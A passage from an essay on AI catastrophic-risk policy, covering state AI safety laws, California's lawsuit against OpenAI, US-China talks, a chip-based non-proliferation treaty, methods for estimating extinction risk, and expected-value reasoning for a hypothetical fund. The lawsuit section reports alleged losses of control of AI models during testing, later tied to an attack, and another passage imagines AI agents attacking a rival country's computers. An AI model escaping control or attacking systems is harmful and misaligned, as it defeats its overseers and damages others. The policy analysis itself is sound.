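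Enforcement also depends on finding violations. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the state's AI safety bill sets no particular standard for what developers disclose about managing risk, so a company with a weak plan complies as long as it follows that plan. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports an allegation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI did not follow its own plan. The group says the company failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control.

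*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before imposing stricter rules. Companies know the most about their own models, so the state trusts them to design safeguards and checks what they tell it. The report accepts that California still needs better outside evaluation and fuller reporting of serious incidents. It makes a reasonable case for SB 53 as a first step but gives little reason to assume that the law already prevents catastrophes.

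### New York, Illinois and Washington

New York's RAISE Act requires nothing until it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that it resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to disclose a safety incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write detailed rules.

Legal summaries differ on who enforces the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) attributes broad enforcement powers to the department, while JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, which covers the version announced earlier, names the state's attorney general as the enforcer. A company preparing for January should check the amended text.

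New York's RAISE Act exempts universities engaged in research and applies only to models developed or operated at least partly in the state, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. It also lacks California's whistleblower protection. Legislators removed a requirement for outside evaluation after fierce opposition. Illinois's law does require outside evaluation, so it is the most useful test of whether mandatory evaluations find problems that companies overlook.

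The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. In June 2026 the Trump administration created a voluntary scheme under which companies can let the government examine models before release. A company that worries about what the government might find can decline to take part. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws, so its effect on safety would depend on whether federal officials used the new power.

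### The suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards.

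Bonta wants the court to order changes at the company and make it surrender any profits from the alleged violations. The state also seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) also reports an allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 losses of control during testing but publicly disclosed only 27.

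If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the civil penalties would total $400,000. It could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. Even so, the court order would probably do more than the penalties to change how OpenAI tests its models.

OpenAI replies that Bonta is singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes a spokesperson who points to the company's detailed published reports and stronger safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations. If Bonta wins, other developers will have more reason to be careful, but they could also become less willing to write down what went wrong. In the complaint, Bonta already accuses OpenAI of withholding detailed information about the incidents.

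The threat of a lawsuit can deter a company that expects to survive its mistakes and pay damages for them. It is a poor safeguard against the largest catastrophes, because they could destroy both the company and the courts that would hear the case.

### The talks between the United States and China

In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

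The talks have so far produced no published obligations that inspectors could verify and no penalties for violations. They have also produced nothing that would stop a terrorist group. A working channel between the governments could still be valuable in a crisis. For example, if one country's AI agents attacked the other's computers, the first country's government could use it to explain quickly that nobody had ordered the attack.

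### Huemer's non-proliferation treaty

Huemer proposes an AI non-proliferation treaty to deal with malicious users, and the nuclear treaty is the obvious model. Aum showed that it makes little sense to rely on the threat of prison to deter such people, but a treaty could still work if it kept the most dangerous models away from them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the spread of AI systems skilled at hacking and virology would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe.

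Nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium, which are rare, physical and hard to make. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced computer chip. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, training a model with 10^26 operations, California's threshold, takes 2.5 × 10^11 seconds of chip time, or about 2.9 million chip-days. Finishing in 100 days would require about 29,000 chips, which would use roughly as much electricity as 30,000 American homes.

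A large AI training run is hard to hide because it needs many advanced chips. Only a few companies can make these chips, so governments could require them to report every sale and keep a register of where the chips go. Inspectors could visit large data centres, count the chips and compare the owner's declared training runs with electricity records. Satellites could look for undeclared sites, and rewards and legal protection could encourage employees to report cheating. If a treaty covered only training runs this large, a country could check compliance without inspecting every office computer.

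But the threshold would soon be too high if training became more efficient. If the computing power needed for the same ability fell by two-thirds each year, about 1,100 chips would be enough after three years. Inspectors would then have to watch many more buildings, including those of ordinary businesses and universities.

Copying is a more serious problem. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that people can copy, unlike a kilogram of plutonium. Someone who obtains the file can run the model with far fewer chips than it took to train. A treaty would therefore need to require strong security at every laboratory and stop companies from publishing the weights of dangerous models. It could not recall models that people have already downloaded. Wiener makes this point about freely available models, many of them developed overseas, when he says "the genie is out of the bottle".

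The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* adds that AI is a general-purpose technology, spreads quickly and is largely in the hands of private companies, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons. Most countries give up nothing by accepting a ban on enriching uranium to weapons grade, but a limit on advanced AI could deprive them of medicines, profits and military strength, so they would have much stronger reasons to refuse or cheat.

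*Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the campaign site If Anyone Builds It, proposes deterring countries from cheating on a strict ban by making clear in advance that others would use force. It cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. That precedent is mixed, because Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors within weeks, which made its remaining nuclear material harder to track. An attack on a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could also start the kind of war that the treaty was meant to make less likely.

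The nuclear treaty allowed five governments to keep their bombs, and an AI version would probably leave the most capable models with the United States and China, even if everyone complied. Martin considers war the largest danger from misuse, and a treaty aimed at private groups would do little to reduce that danger.

The treaty is still worth pursuing for the newest and most expensive models, where compliance is easiest to check. It could keep small groups from getting dangerous abilities for some years, giving others time to develop vaccines, screen orders for synthetic DNA and repair software. It is much less likely to stop those groups permanently.

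### What effective deterrence is worth to the fund

In the higher estimate for the invented fund, 200 malicious groups each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year. If deterrence persuaded 80% of them to give up, 40 would remain. Denial, through controls on materials and safeguards on AI models, could instead cut each group's chance to 1 in 10,000. The table shows the yearly risk that at least one group succeeds, and the total after the board adds a separate 1% risk, also invented, of catastrophes that don't involve malice.

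| Protection | Yearly misuse risk | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 19% |
| Deterrence stops 80% of groups | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| Denial cuts each group's chance tenfold | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Both | 0.4% | 1.4% |

If both work, the misuse risk falls by about 98%, a strong result for step 3. But the threat of punishment doesn't reduce the other 1% risk, which then makes up about 70% of the total.

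The second row is probably too optimistic, because it assumes the groups that give up are as dangerous as those that don't. Suppose the 160 groups that law can deter each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, while the 40 fanatical ones each have a 1 in 1,000 chance. The misuse risk starts at 5.4%, and deterring all 160 reduces it only to 3.9%. An official who counts how many groups have given up would report an 80% success rate, although the risk has fallen by little more than a quarter.

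A board member who saw the last row of the table and proposed giving nothing to work on misuse would be half right. Effective treaties are a good reason to worry less about misuse and to expect less from new measures against it. When the risk is already 0.4%, a new project that halves each remaining group's chance removes only 0.2 percentage points a year, compared with almost nine points when the groups face no restraint.

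The low risk of misuse is also a reason to maintain the measures that made it low, just as countries keep vaccinating children against measles even though few of them catch it. If the controls on materials lapsed, the risk would rise from 0.4% to 3.9%. If deterrence lapsed but the controls remained, it would rise to 2.0%.

Treaties and controls can be cheap to maintain, which makes their upkeep easy to neglect. The Biological Weapons Convention has a support office of about four people, while the organisation that inspects chemical weapons has around 500 staff. The invented board could reasonably fund no new project on misuse this year and still reserve money to keep existing inspections, export controls and DNA screening running. It would also need to check whether new AI models were raising each group's chance of success, because a treaty protects people less as weapons become easier to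 make.

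## Putting a probability on something that has never happened

So far the fund has used invented risks, such as 1% a year from causes that don't require malice. A real board needs figures it can defend. It can draw on the fact that AI has not yet caused an existential catastrophe, surveys of researchers, forecasting tournaments, or arguments that break a catastrophe into steps. Estimates range from about one in a million to 99.9%, depending on the source.

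### What seventy clean years prove

AI became a field of research in 1956 and has not caused a catastrophe in the 70 years since. Under the rule of three, a statistical shortcut, an event that has not happened in n trials probably has no more than a 3/n chance of happening in any one trial. Counting each year as a trial gives an upper limit of 3/70, or about 4% a year.

The rule comes from asking how large the yearly chance p could be before 70 years without the event would be surprising. The chance of 70 such years in a row is (1 − p)^70, which falls to 5% when p is about 4.2%. That figure is an upper bound, not an estimate, since a risk of zero would fit the record even better.

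The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule that gives a single estimate. It assumes that, before any trials, every probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After s events in n trials, the chance of an event in the next trial is then:

(s + 1) / (n + 2) = 1/72, or 1.4%

Much of that 1.4% comes from the starting assumption that a yearly chance of 90% is as plausible as one of 1%. The same reasoning gives a 50% chance of at least one catastrophe in the next 70 years, which few people would accept when the only evidence is that none has happened so far.

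Both rules also assume that every year carries the same risk. For most of the 70 years, AI systems played board games, sorted post or recommended films. Their harmlessness is poor evidence about agents that can break into other companies' computers. If only years with comparable systems count, the record is much shorter and rules out much less:

| Clean years that count | Highest yearly risk that fits the record (95% confidence) | Laplace's estimate |
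|---|---|---|
| 70, since AI research began | 4.2% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 26% | 8.3% |
| 4, roughly since the release of ChatGPT | 53% | 17% |

Nobody should conclude that the yearly risk is 17%. Four years are simply too few to tell a dangerous technology from a safe one.

Extinction raises another difficulty, because no one survives to observe it. Suppose AI has a 1% chance of wiping everyone out each year on 1,000 planets, and a 5% chance on another 1,000. After 70 years, people remain on about 495 of the safer planets and 28 of the riskier ones, and historians on all 523 find no extinction in their planet's past. A historian who knew that the planets had started out evenly split between the two risks could still infer that theirs was probably one of the safer ones. Philosophers disagree about whether people who know only their own planet may reason this way. The difficulty is much smaller for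 catastrophes that leave plenty of survivors, so the absence of those catastrophes is better evidence that the risk is low.

A longer survival record gives a lower upper limit on the estimated risk of extinction, but only from the dangers present during that record. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) cite an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that the risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes is below 1 in 870,000 a year. They also cite the risk researcher Seth Baum's warning that modern civilisation is fragile in ways that early humans were not. The estimate does not cover risks from AI, which early humans did not face.

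### Asking AI researchers

The most quoted figure in the debate is 5%. It comes from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, which Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In one question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%.

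The 5% is therefore not the probability that everyone dies. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that nobody can tell how much of it refers to literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the share is low. The survey question's wording is close to the definition of existential risk, so a board can use the figure for that, but labelling it "extinction" would be misleading.

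A median also doesn't show how much people disagree. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of extinction or something equally bad at 10% or more, while many others answered close to zero. The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high answers.

The researchers' answers are also inconsistent. The survey randomly assigned respondents to different versions of the question, one of which asked only about catastrophes caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. These are a subset of the catastrophes AI could cause, yet the median answer for the subset was 10%, twice the median for the whole. Answers about timing varied even more. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median date by which machines could do people's work moved by more than 69 years depending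 on how the question described that work.

Only 15% of the researchers invited took part, and critics suspect that worried people were more likely to answer. AI Impacts reasonably replies that the invitation did not mention risk and that respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. A self-selected audience can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a Harvard University event on the subject gave a median of around 50% to a similar question.

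It is harder to know whether people mean 5% when they write it. In a separate study, researchers told college graduates the odds of some unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then asked them to estimate the chance of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of other graduates who answered in percentages. Grace replies that someone who believed the chance was one in a million would type 0% or 1%, not 5%. That is plausible for researchers who work with numbers every day, but nobody has repeated the experiment on them.

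Lists of famous people's estimates are weaker evidence than any survey. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects figures from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It notes that some of these people mean only extinction, while others include permanent disempowerment. The average of such a list also means very little because journalists ask for numbers from people with striking views.

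### Experts against superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events such as elections and wars. They know less about AI than researchers do but have more practice with probabilities. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought both groups together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Over four months, 169 forecasters made predictions alone, then in teams, and tried to change one another's minds (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*).

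In a forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. The tournament counted a fall to fewer than 5,000 people as extinction. For a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were about 2% and 12%. Participants argued for months, with rewards for persuasive reasoning, but the gap hardly narrowed. Individual forecasts varied more widely, from about one in a million to 37%, even without the most extreme answers at each end.

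Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. The median superforecaster had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the median expert 8.6%. AI systems did it in July 2025. The experts came closer, but that is little reason to trust them more on extinction, because the institute found little connection between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their long-term fears.

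The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey of experts called LEAP. A LEAP report gave 23% as the probability of a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. The experts had actually predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched events. A reader spotted the difference, and the institute's page *Introducing LEAP* now carries the corrected wording. Because a forecast is easily misreported in this way, a legislator who receives a percentage should ask for the exact question behind it.

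### Multiplying the steps

Instead of asking for one number, an analyst can ask what would have to go wrong and give each step its own probability. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne do this in *AI Survival Stories*. They describe four ways in which humanity could survive:

1. Technical barriers stop AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
2. Humanity bans the research that would make them so.
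3. Extremely powerful systems arrive, but their goals don't lead them to destroy humanity.
4. People reliably detect and disable the systems whose goals would.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four safeguards fail. Each probability assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed, so the method allows for the dependence between conditions that complicated RAND's scenarios. Someone who gives each safeguard a 50% chance of working gets a probability of destruction of 0.5⁴, or about 6%. A pessimist who gives each a 10% chance gets 0.9⁴, or about 66%, and an optimist who gives each a 90% chance gets 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. The two differ only ninefold on each safeguard's chance of failing, but the pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the optimist's.

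Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the existential risk from AI is at least 5%, because a lower figure requires a lot of confidence that humanity will survive. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity. To keep the total risk below 5%, that person must also be more than 75% sure that humanity would survive if it did.

This is a good way to find out where two people disagree, but a poor way to find the true probability, because the result depends on how many safeguards the analyst lists. With two more 50% safeguards, the 6% falls to 1.6%. The philosophers also use a time frame of a few thousand years and count near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy as destruction. If the 6% were spread evenly over 2,000 years, the annual risk would be about 1 in 31,000, which is a very different input for a fund that makes annual grants.

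### The case against using any of these numbers

In July 2024 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published an essay titled *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count similar past events, as insurers do, but human extinction by AI has none. The second is to calculate it from a theory, as astronomers use the laws of physics to calculate an asteroid's path, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI catastrophe. The third is personal judgement, which they think a government shouldn't impose on citizens who could reasonably reject it.

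They add that nobody can check whether a forecaster estimates such risks well. Suppose Anna gives a catastrophe a 1% chance this year and Ben gives it 0.01%. The usual measure, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If no catastrophe happens, Anna's penalty is 0.0001 and Ben's is 0.00000001. Both scores look excellent, and the difference is too small to notice once they are combined with scores on ordinary questions. Telling the two forecasters apart would take hundreds of comparable risks, and if Anna is right, several of those would end in catastrophe.

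Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who enter AI research tend to believe in its power.

Their argument is a strong objection to basing a law on a single figure. It would be unwise to ban a technology because the median researcher said 5%, when rewording the question produces 10%. But ignoring the risk also amounts to guessing its size. AI Impacts makes this point about policy in general, arguing that a government choosing between rushing a technology and regulating it is betting on the future, whether or not it writes down the odds. If the odds are written down, other people can at least object to them.

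### How forecasts of AI progress turned out

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found that forecasters had generally underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This record gives little reason to discount forecasters’ fears on the grounds that they habitually exaggerate what AI will be able to do.

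Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, expected faster progress than most, but AI improved even faster than he predicted. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics. OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, about 28 years before that date, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

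The pattern has exceptions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for that year were mostly close. For FrontierMath, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The one clear miss was on a test of hacking skill, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Todd adds that most forecasters rightly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

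This record weakens the suspicion that people who work on AI inflate everything about it. It also removes a reason for complacency, because an extinction estimate that assumed slow progress probably put too little risk in the next few years. But Todd's results do not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's main point, since researchers who were wrong by 28 years about mathematics, a subject close to their own, are hardly a reliable source on extinction.

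### Why the skill does not carry over

Forecasting a test score mostly means extending a trend, and forecasters see the result within months, so they can learn from their mistakes. Todd attributes some of his errors to misreading a curve and says his forecasts improved once he corrected this. Forecasters couldn't learn from an extinction in this way, because nobody would be left to make another forecast.

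Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, points out that scenarios involving an engineered virus or nuclear weapons depend on facts from virology and military science, which AI researchers have no special knowledge of. A forecaster might predict next year's models perfectly and still not know whether a virus could reach every isolated island.

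Extinction also depends on how people respond. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, revisits *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 essay by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots that reason in writing and then become agents. He also expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided along ideological lines, but these predictions mostly failed. *AI 2027*, a later scenario from his team, has been roughly right about the technology but wrongly predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026.

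People can even underestimate what AI can do and overestimate the harm it will cause. The forecasters in Hong and colleagues' biology trial, for example, greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI.

A board might ask an AI to forecast the risk, hoping to avoid human error. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people at traditional questions, but researchers still have to find out how far that success extends to less traditional ones. Those include the conditional questions the fund needs answered, such as how much the risk would fall if it paid for shutdown tests.

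### When the argument itself is wrong

Some people do give reasons for a very low number, and these need a different check. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, then all at Oxford, observed that a calculated probability holds only if the calculation is sound. If X is the disaster and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

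Experts usually report only P(X if A). When that number is tiny, the second half of the formula can be far larger.

Their main example was the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite published estimates of the risk from an earlier collider, ranging from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 million. Suppose a physicist calculates a risk of 1 in a billion, but one such argument in 1,000 contains a serious mistake. Suppose also that the risk is 1 in 10,000 if this argument contains one. The possibility of a mistake then contributes 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 10 million, which is 100 times the physicist's figure.

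Careful experts make such mistakes. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release about six megatons. It released fifteen, because one form of lithium that they had assumed would not contribute added to the explosion. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

Arguments about AI are much less exact than nuclear physics. Suppose an adviser tells the invented board that AI systems will always depend on people, and therefore puts the risk of an existential catastrophe in the next ten years at 1 in a million. The members find the argument convincing but see a 5% chance that it contains a serious error, in which case they would put the risk at 1%. Their own estimate should be:

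0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or about 1 in 2,000

That is 500 times the adviser's number, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the adviser is wrong. To report 1 in a million, the board would have to be nearly certain of the argument as well as its conclusion.

The correction also applies to alarming arguments. Someone whose argument gives a 95% chance of doom, but who sees a 20% chance that the argument is flawed and would say 5% without it, should report 77%. Doubt pulls every estimate towards what a person would believe without the argument. This can multiply a tiny probability by hundreds, but it reduces a high one by only a fraction. The fallback figure of 1% does not come from the formula, and someone could invent a large one to make any far-fetched story look serious, so the board should give reasons for its fallback too.

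### Stating a range

An estimate is usable only if it names the event, the deadline and the source. The estimates from the tournament, the researchers and Anthropic's Evan Hubinger all have different deadlines, so the board first has to convert them. The simplest method assumes that the yearly chance stays constant:

| Source | Original estimate | Same risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% by 2100 | 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000 |
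| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% within 100 years | 0.5%, or 1 in 200 |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Above 10% within ten years | At least 10%, or 1 in 10 |

The conversion is rough because the chance will change as AI systems change. The definitions also differ, since the researchers included permanent disempowerment, while Hubinger meant the death of all humans. A careful board would note these differences next to the numbers.

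The range also should not be narrowed to make it look more professional. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini describes asking people for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answers to various questions about AI. They could have guaranteed being right by answering "between 0% and 100%", but when asked where the best system would rank in programming contests, they gave ranges so narrow that at most half could turn out to be right.

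Averaging the three figures would hide a choice about how far to trust the highest, which is Hubinger's. The ordinary average is 3.5%, while the geometric mean (the cube root of their product) is 0.6%. If the board gives Hubinger's figure a weight of only 10% and splits the rest equally between the other two, the weighted average is still about 1.25%, and four-fifths of that comes from Hubinger's figure.

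The invented board therefore keeps all three probabilities: 1 in 2,000, 1 in 200 and 1 in 10 over ten years. It tests every large grant against each. If a grant is worth making even at 1 in 2,000, the members don't have to agree on the probability. If it is worth making only at 1 in 10, members who vote for it should say they are relying on that figure and explain why they believe it.

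## Choosing a rule for comparing unlikely catastrophes with certain harms

The invented board has three probabilities for an existential catastrophe, but to choose between paying for shutdown tests and paying for legal aid, it also needs a rule for weighing a small chance of an enormous loss against a much smaller but certain one. The usual rule is to compare expected values. Critics object that this gives far-fetched disasters too much weight, and some philosophers think no calculation can capture what we owe to people whom AI is already harming.

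### Expected value and the break-even point

Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose the board has $10 million left and two applications. Option A would certainly prevent 200 deaths by correcting faulty hospital software. Option B would make a catastrophe that kills 10 million people slightly less likely. If it lowers the probability by d, it prevents 10,000,000 × d deaths on average. The two options break even when:

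10,000,000 × d = 200, so d = 1/50,000

If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, d is 200 divided by eight billion, or 1 in 40 million.

These figures are reductions in the risk. No grant would remove the whole risk, so a board member can't justify Option B by pointing out that a 1 in 200 risk is far above 1 in 40 million. The board would do better to ask what share of the risk the $10 million would have to remove.

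| Whole risk over ten years | Share to remove if 10 million would die | Share to remove if eight billion would die |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 4 million |
| 1 in 200 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | More than all of it | 1 in 40 |

The first three rows use the board's own probabilities for an existential catastrophe. The risk of a smaller catastrophe is probably higher. In the bottom row, Option B could not match Option A even if it removed all risk of the smaller catastrophe.

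Nobody has measured what share of the risk a grant removes, so the board has to rely on guesses. In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (2023), the philosopher Petra Kosonen makes a guess that she considers conservative. According to a forum *Summary* of the paper, she assumes that AI has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction in the next 100 years and that $1 billion of safety work would remove 1% of that risk, a reduction of 1 in 100,000. If $10 million buys a hundredth of that reduction, it lowers the risk by 1 in 10 million and prevents 800 deaths on average, four times as many as Option A. But if $1 billion would remove only 0.25% of the risk, the two options tie.

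The result also depends on what else the money could buy. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism* (2022), cites a 2019 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that bednets against malaria prevent one young child's death per $3,710 spent. At that price, $10 million would prevent about 2,700 deaths. On these figures, Option B beats the hospital software but loses to bednets, at least if only people alive today count. Although the fund cannot buy bednets, the legislature that created it could.

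A grant can also increase the risk it is meant to reduce. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad notes that some leading writers on existential risk oppose research into deflecting asteroids, because people could use the same technology to steer one towards Earth. Suppose Option B has a 60% chance of lowering the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 20,000 and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The average reduction is 1 in 100,000, half of what Option B needs if 10 million people would die.

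### Pascal's mugging and Pascal's wager

Expected value can also lead to absurd choices when the chances are tiny and the stakes are huge. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines an unarmed mugger who bargains with Blaise Pascal for his wallet. The mugger promises to return the next day with ten times the money in it, then with 2,000 times. Pascal refuses because he finds the larger promise much less believable than the smaller one.

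The mugger then claims to have magical powers and offers Pascal extra days of happy life in exchange for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to him. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will deliver them at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days, which gives the offer an expected value of 100 days. Pascal finds no flaw in the arithmetic and hands over the wallet.

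Pascal at first assigned lower probabilities to larger promises, but he stopped once the offer involved magic. A board can be more consistent. A claim that a project would save a trillion future people is harder to believe than a claim that it would save a billion, so the applicant should have to provide more evidence. This helps, but the probability may not fall as fast as the claimed benefit grows.

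*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* shows that a Pascal's mugging doesn't need magic. A stranger in a pub asks for a pint, and the argument for agreeing relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and a minute chance that everyday actions affect it. An applicant could defend almost any project this way, so the board should ask how the project would reduce the risk before multiplying the probability by the stakes.

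Richards and colleagues compare the case for prioritising extinction by AI with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God, however unlikely it is that God exists, because hell is infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so it outweighs everything else. They argue that anyone who accepted this reasoning about AI should want to stop all AI research or even bomb data centres. They suspect that most AI researchers want neither, and infer that these researchers consider extinction a remote possibility.

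The comparison is a good objection to treating extinction as infinitely bad. It does not apply to the break-even calculation, where eight billion deaths are a finite loss and Option A can be the better choice. Expected value doesn't automatically favour bombing data centres, since that could start a war. The researchers' behaviour is weak evidence about the risk, because someone who thinks the risk is high may keep working because they believe a more careless person would take the job.

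Richards and colleagues object to making existential risk from AI a priority on the level of climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, but they do not want research on it to stop.

### Whether to ignore very small chances

The philosopher Bradley Monton would treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake, and so refuse the mugger. *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) argues that in some situations, people who always choose the highest expected value will very probably end up poor and close to death needlessly. Wilkinson reports that Monton also defends his rule on the grounds that each of us lives only once, and too briefly for rare wins to make up for the losses.

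Ignoring very unlikely outcomes requires a probability threshold. In 1777, the French naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, which was about the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, because such a man ignores that risk. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. Monton thinks that people may set their own threshold, within reason.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* objects that people who ignore small chances may be wrong to do so. It also points out that each possible order of a shuffled pack of cards has a chance of about 1 in 8 × 10^67, yet one of them is certain to come up.

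The more serious problem for a board is that the board can move a risk below the threshold by describing the risk more narrowly. Kosonen's example is extinction by an asteroid on one day in 2055. Similarly, a 1 in 200 risk over ten years is about 1 in 730,000 on any one day, which is below both Buffon's threshold and Condorcet's.

Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues more modestly that we sometimes have good reasons to round very low probabilities down to zero, depending on the evidence. This seems right in the mugger's case, since Pascal has no evidence that could distinguish a chance of 1 in 10 quadrillion from one a thousand times smaller.

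Wilkinson defends a view he calls fanaticism, which holds that for any probability above zero, however small, some prize is large enough to make that chance of winning it better than a modest benefit for certain. He agrees that this sounds wrong but argues that the alternatives are worse.

One argument for fanaticism builds up in small steps. In *Tiny probabilities of great value*, Kosonen retells a story in which someone with one year left to live meets the devil. The devil offers ten happy years with a probability of 99.9%, and immediate death otherwise. That looks like a good trade. He then offers 100 years in exchange for a 0.1% lower chance of surviving, and keeps making similar offers. Each trade looks as good as the last, but after about 50,000 of them the person has less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of surviving.

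To avoid this, the person has to refuse, at some point, a trade that offers ten times as much life for a tiny extra risk. Beckstead and Thomas (2021), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that every theory of such choices has at least one of three unattractive features. It recommends risking great gains at terrible odds, it recommends passing up great gains to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or it ranks one option above a second and the second above a third, but not the first above the third.

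Someone could also avoid fanaticism by holding that extra lives matter less when many people have already had good lives. Wilkinson objects that a choice made today could then depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt. On that view, the board might need to find out how well ancient Egyptians lived before it could choose between hospital software and shutdown tests.

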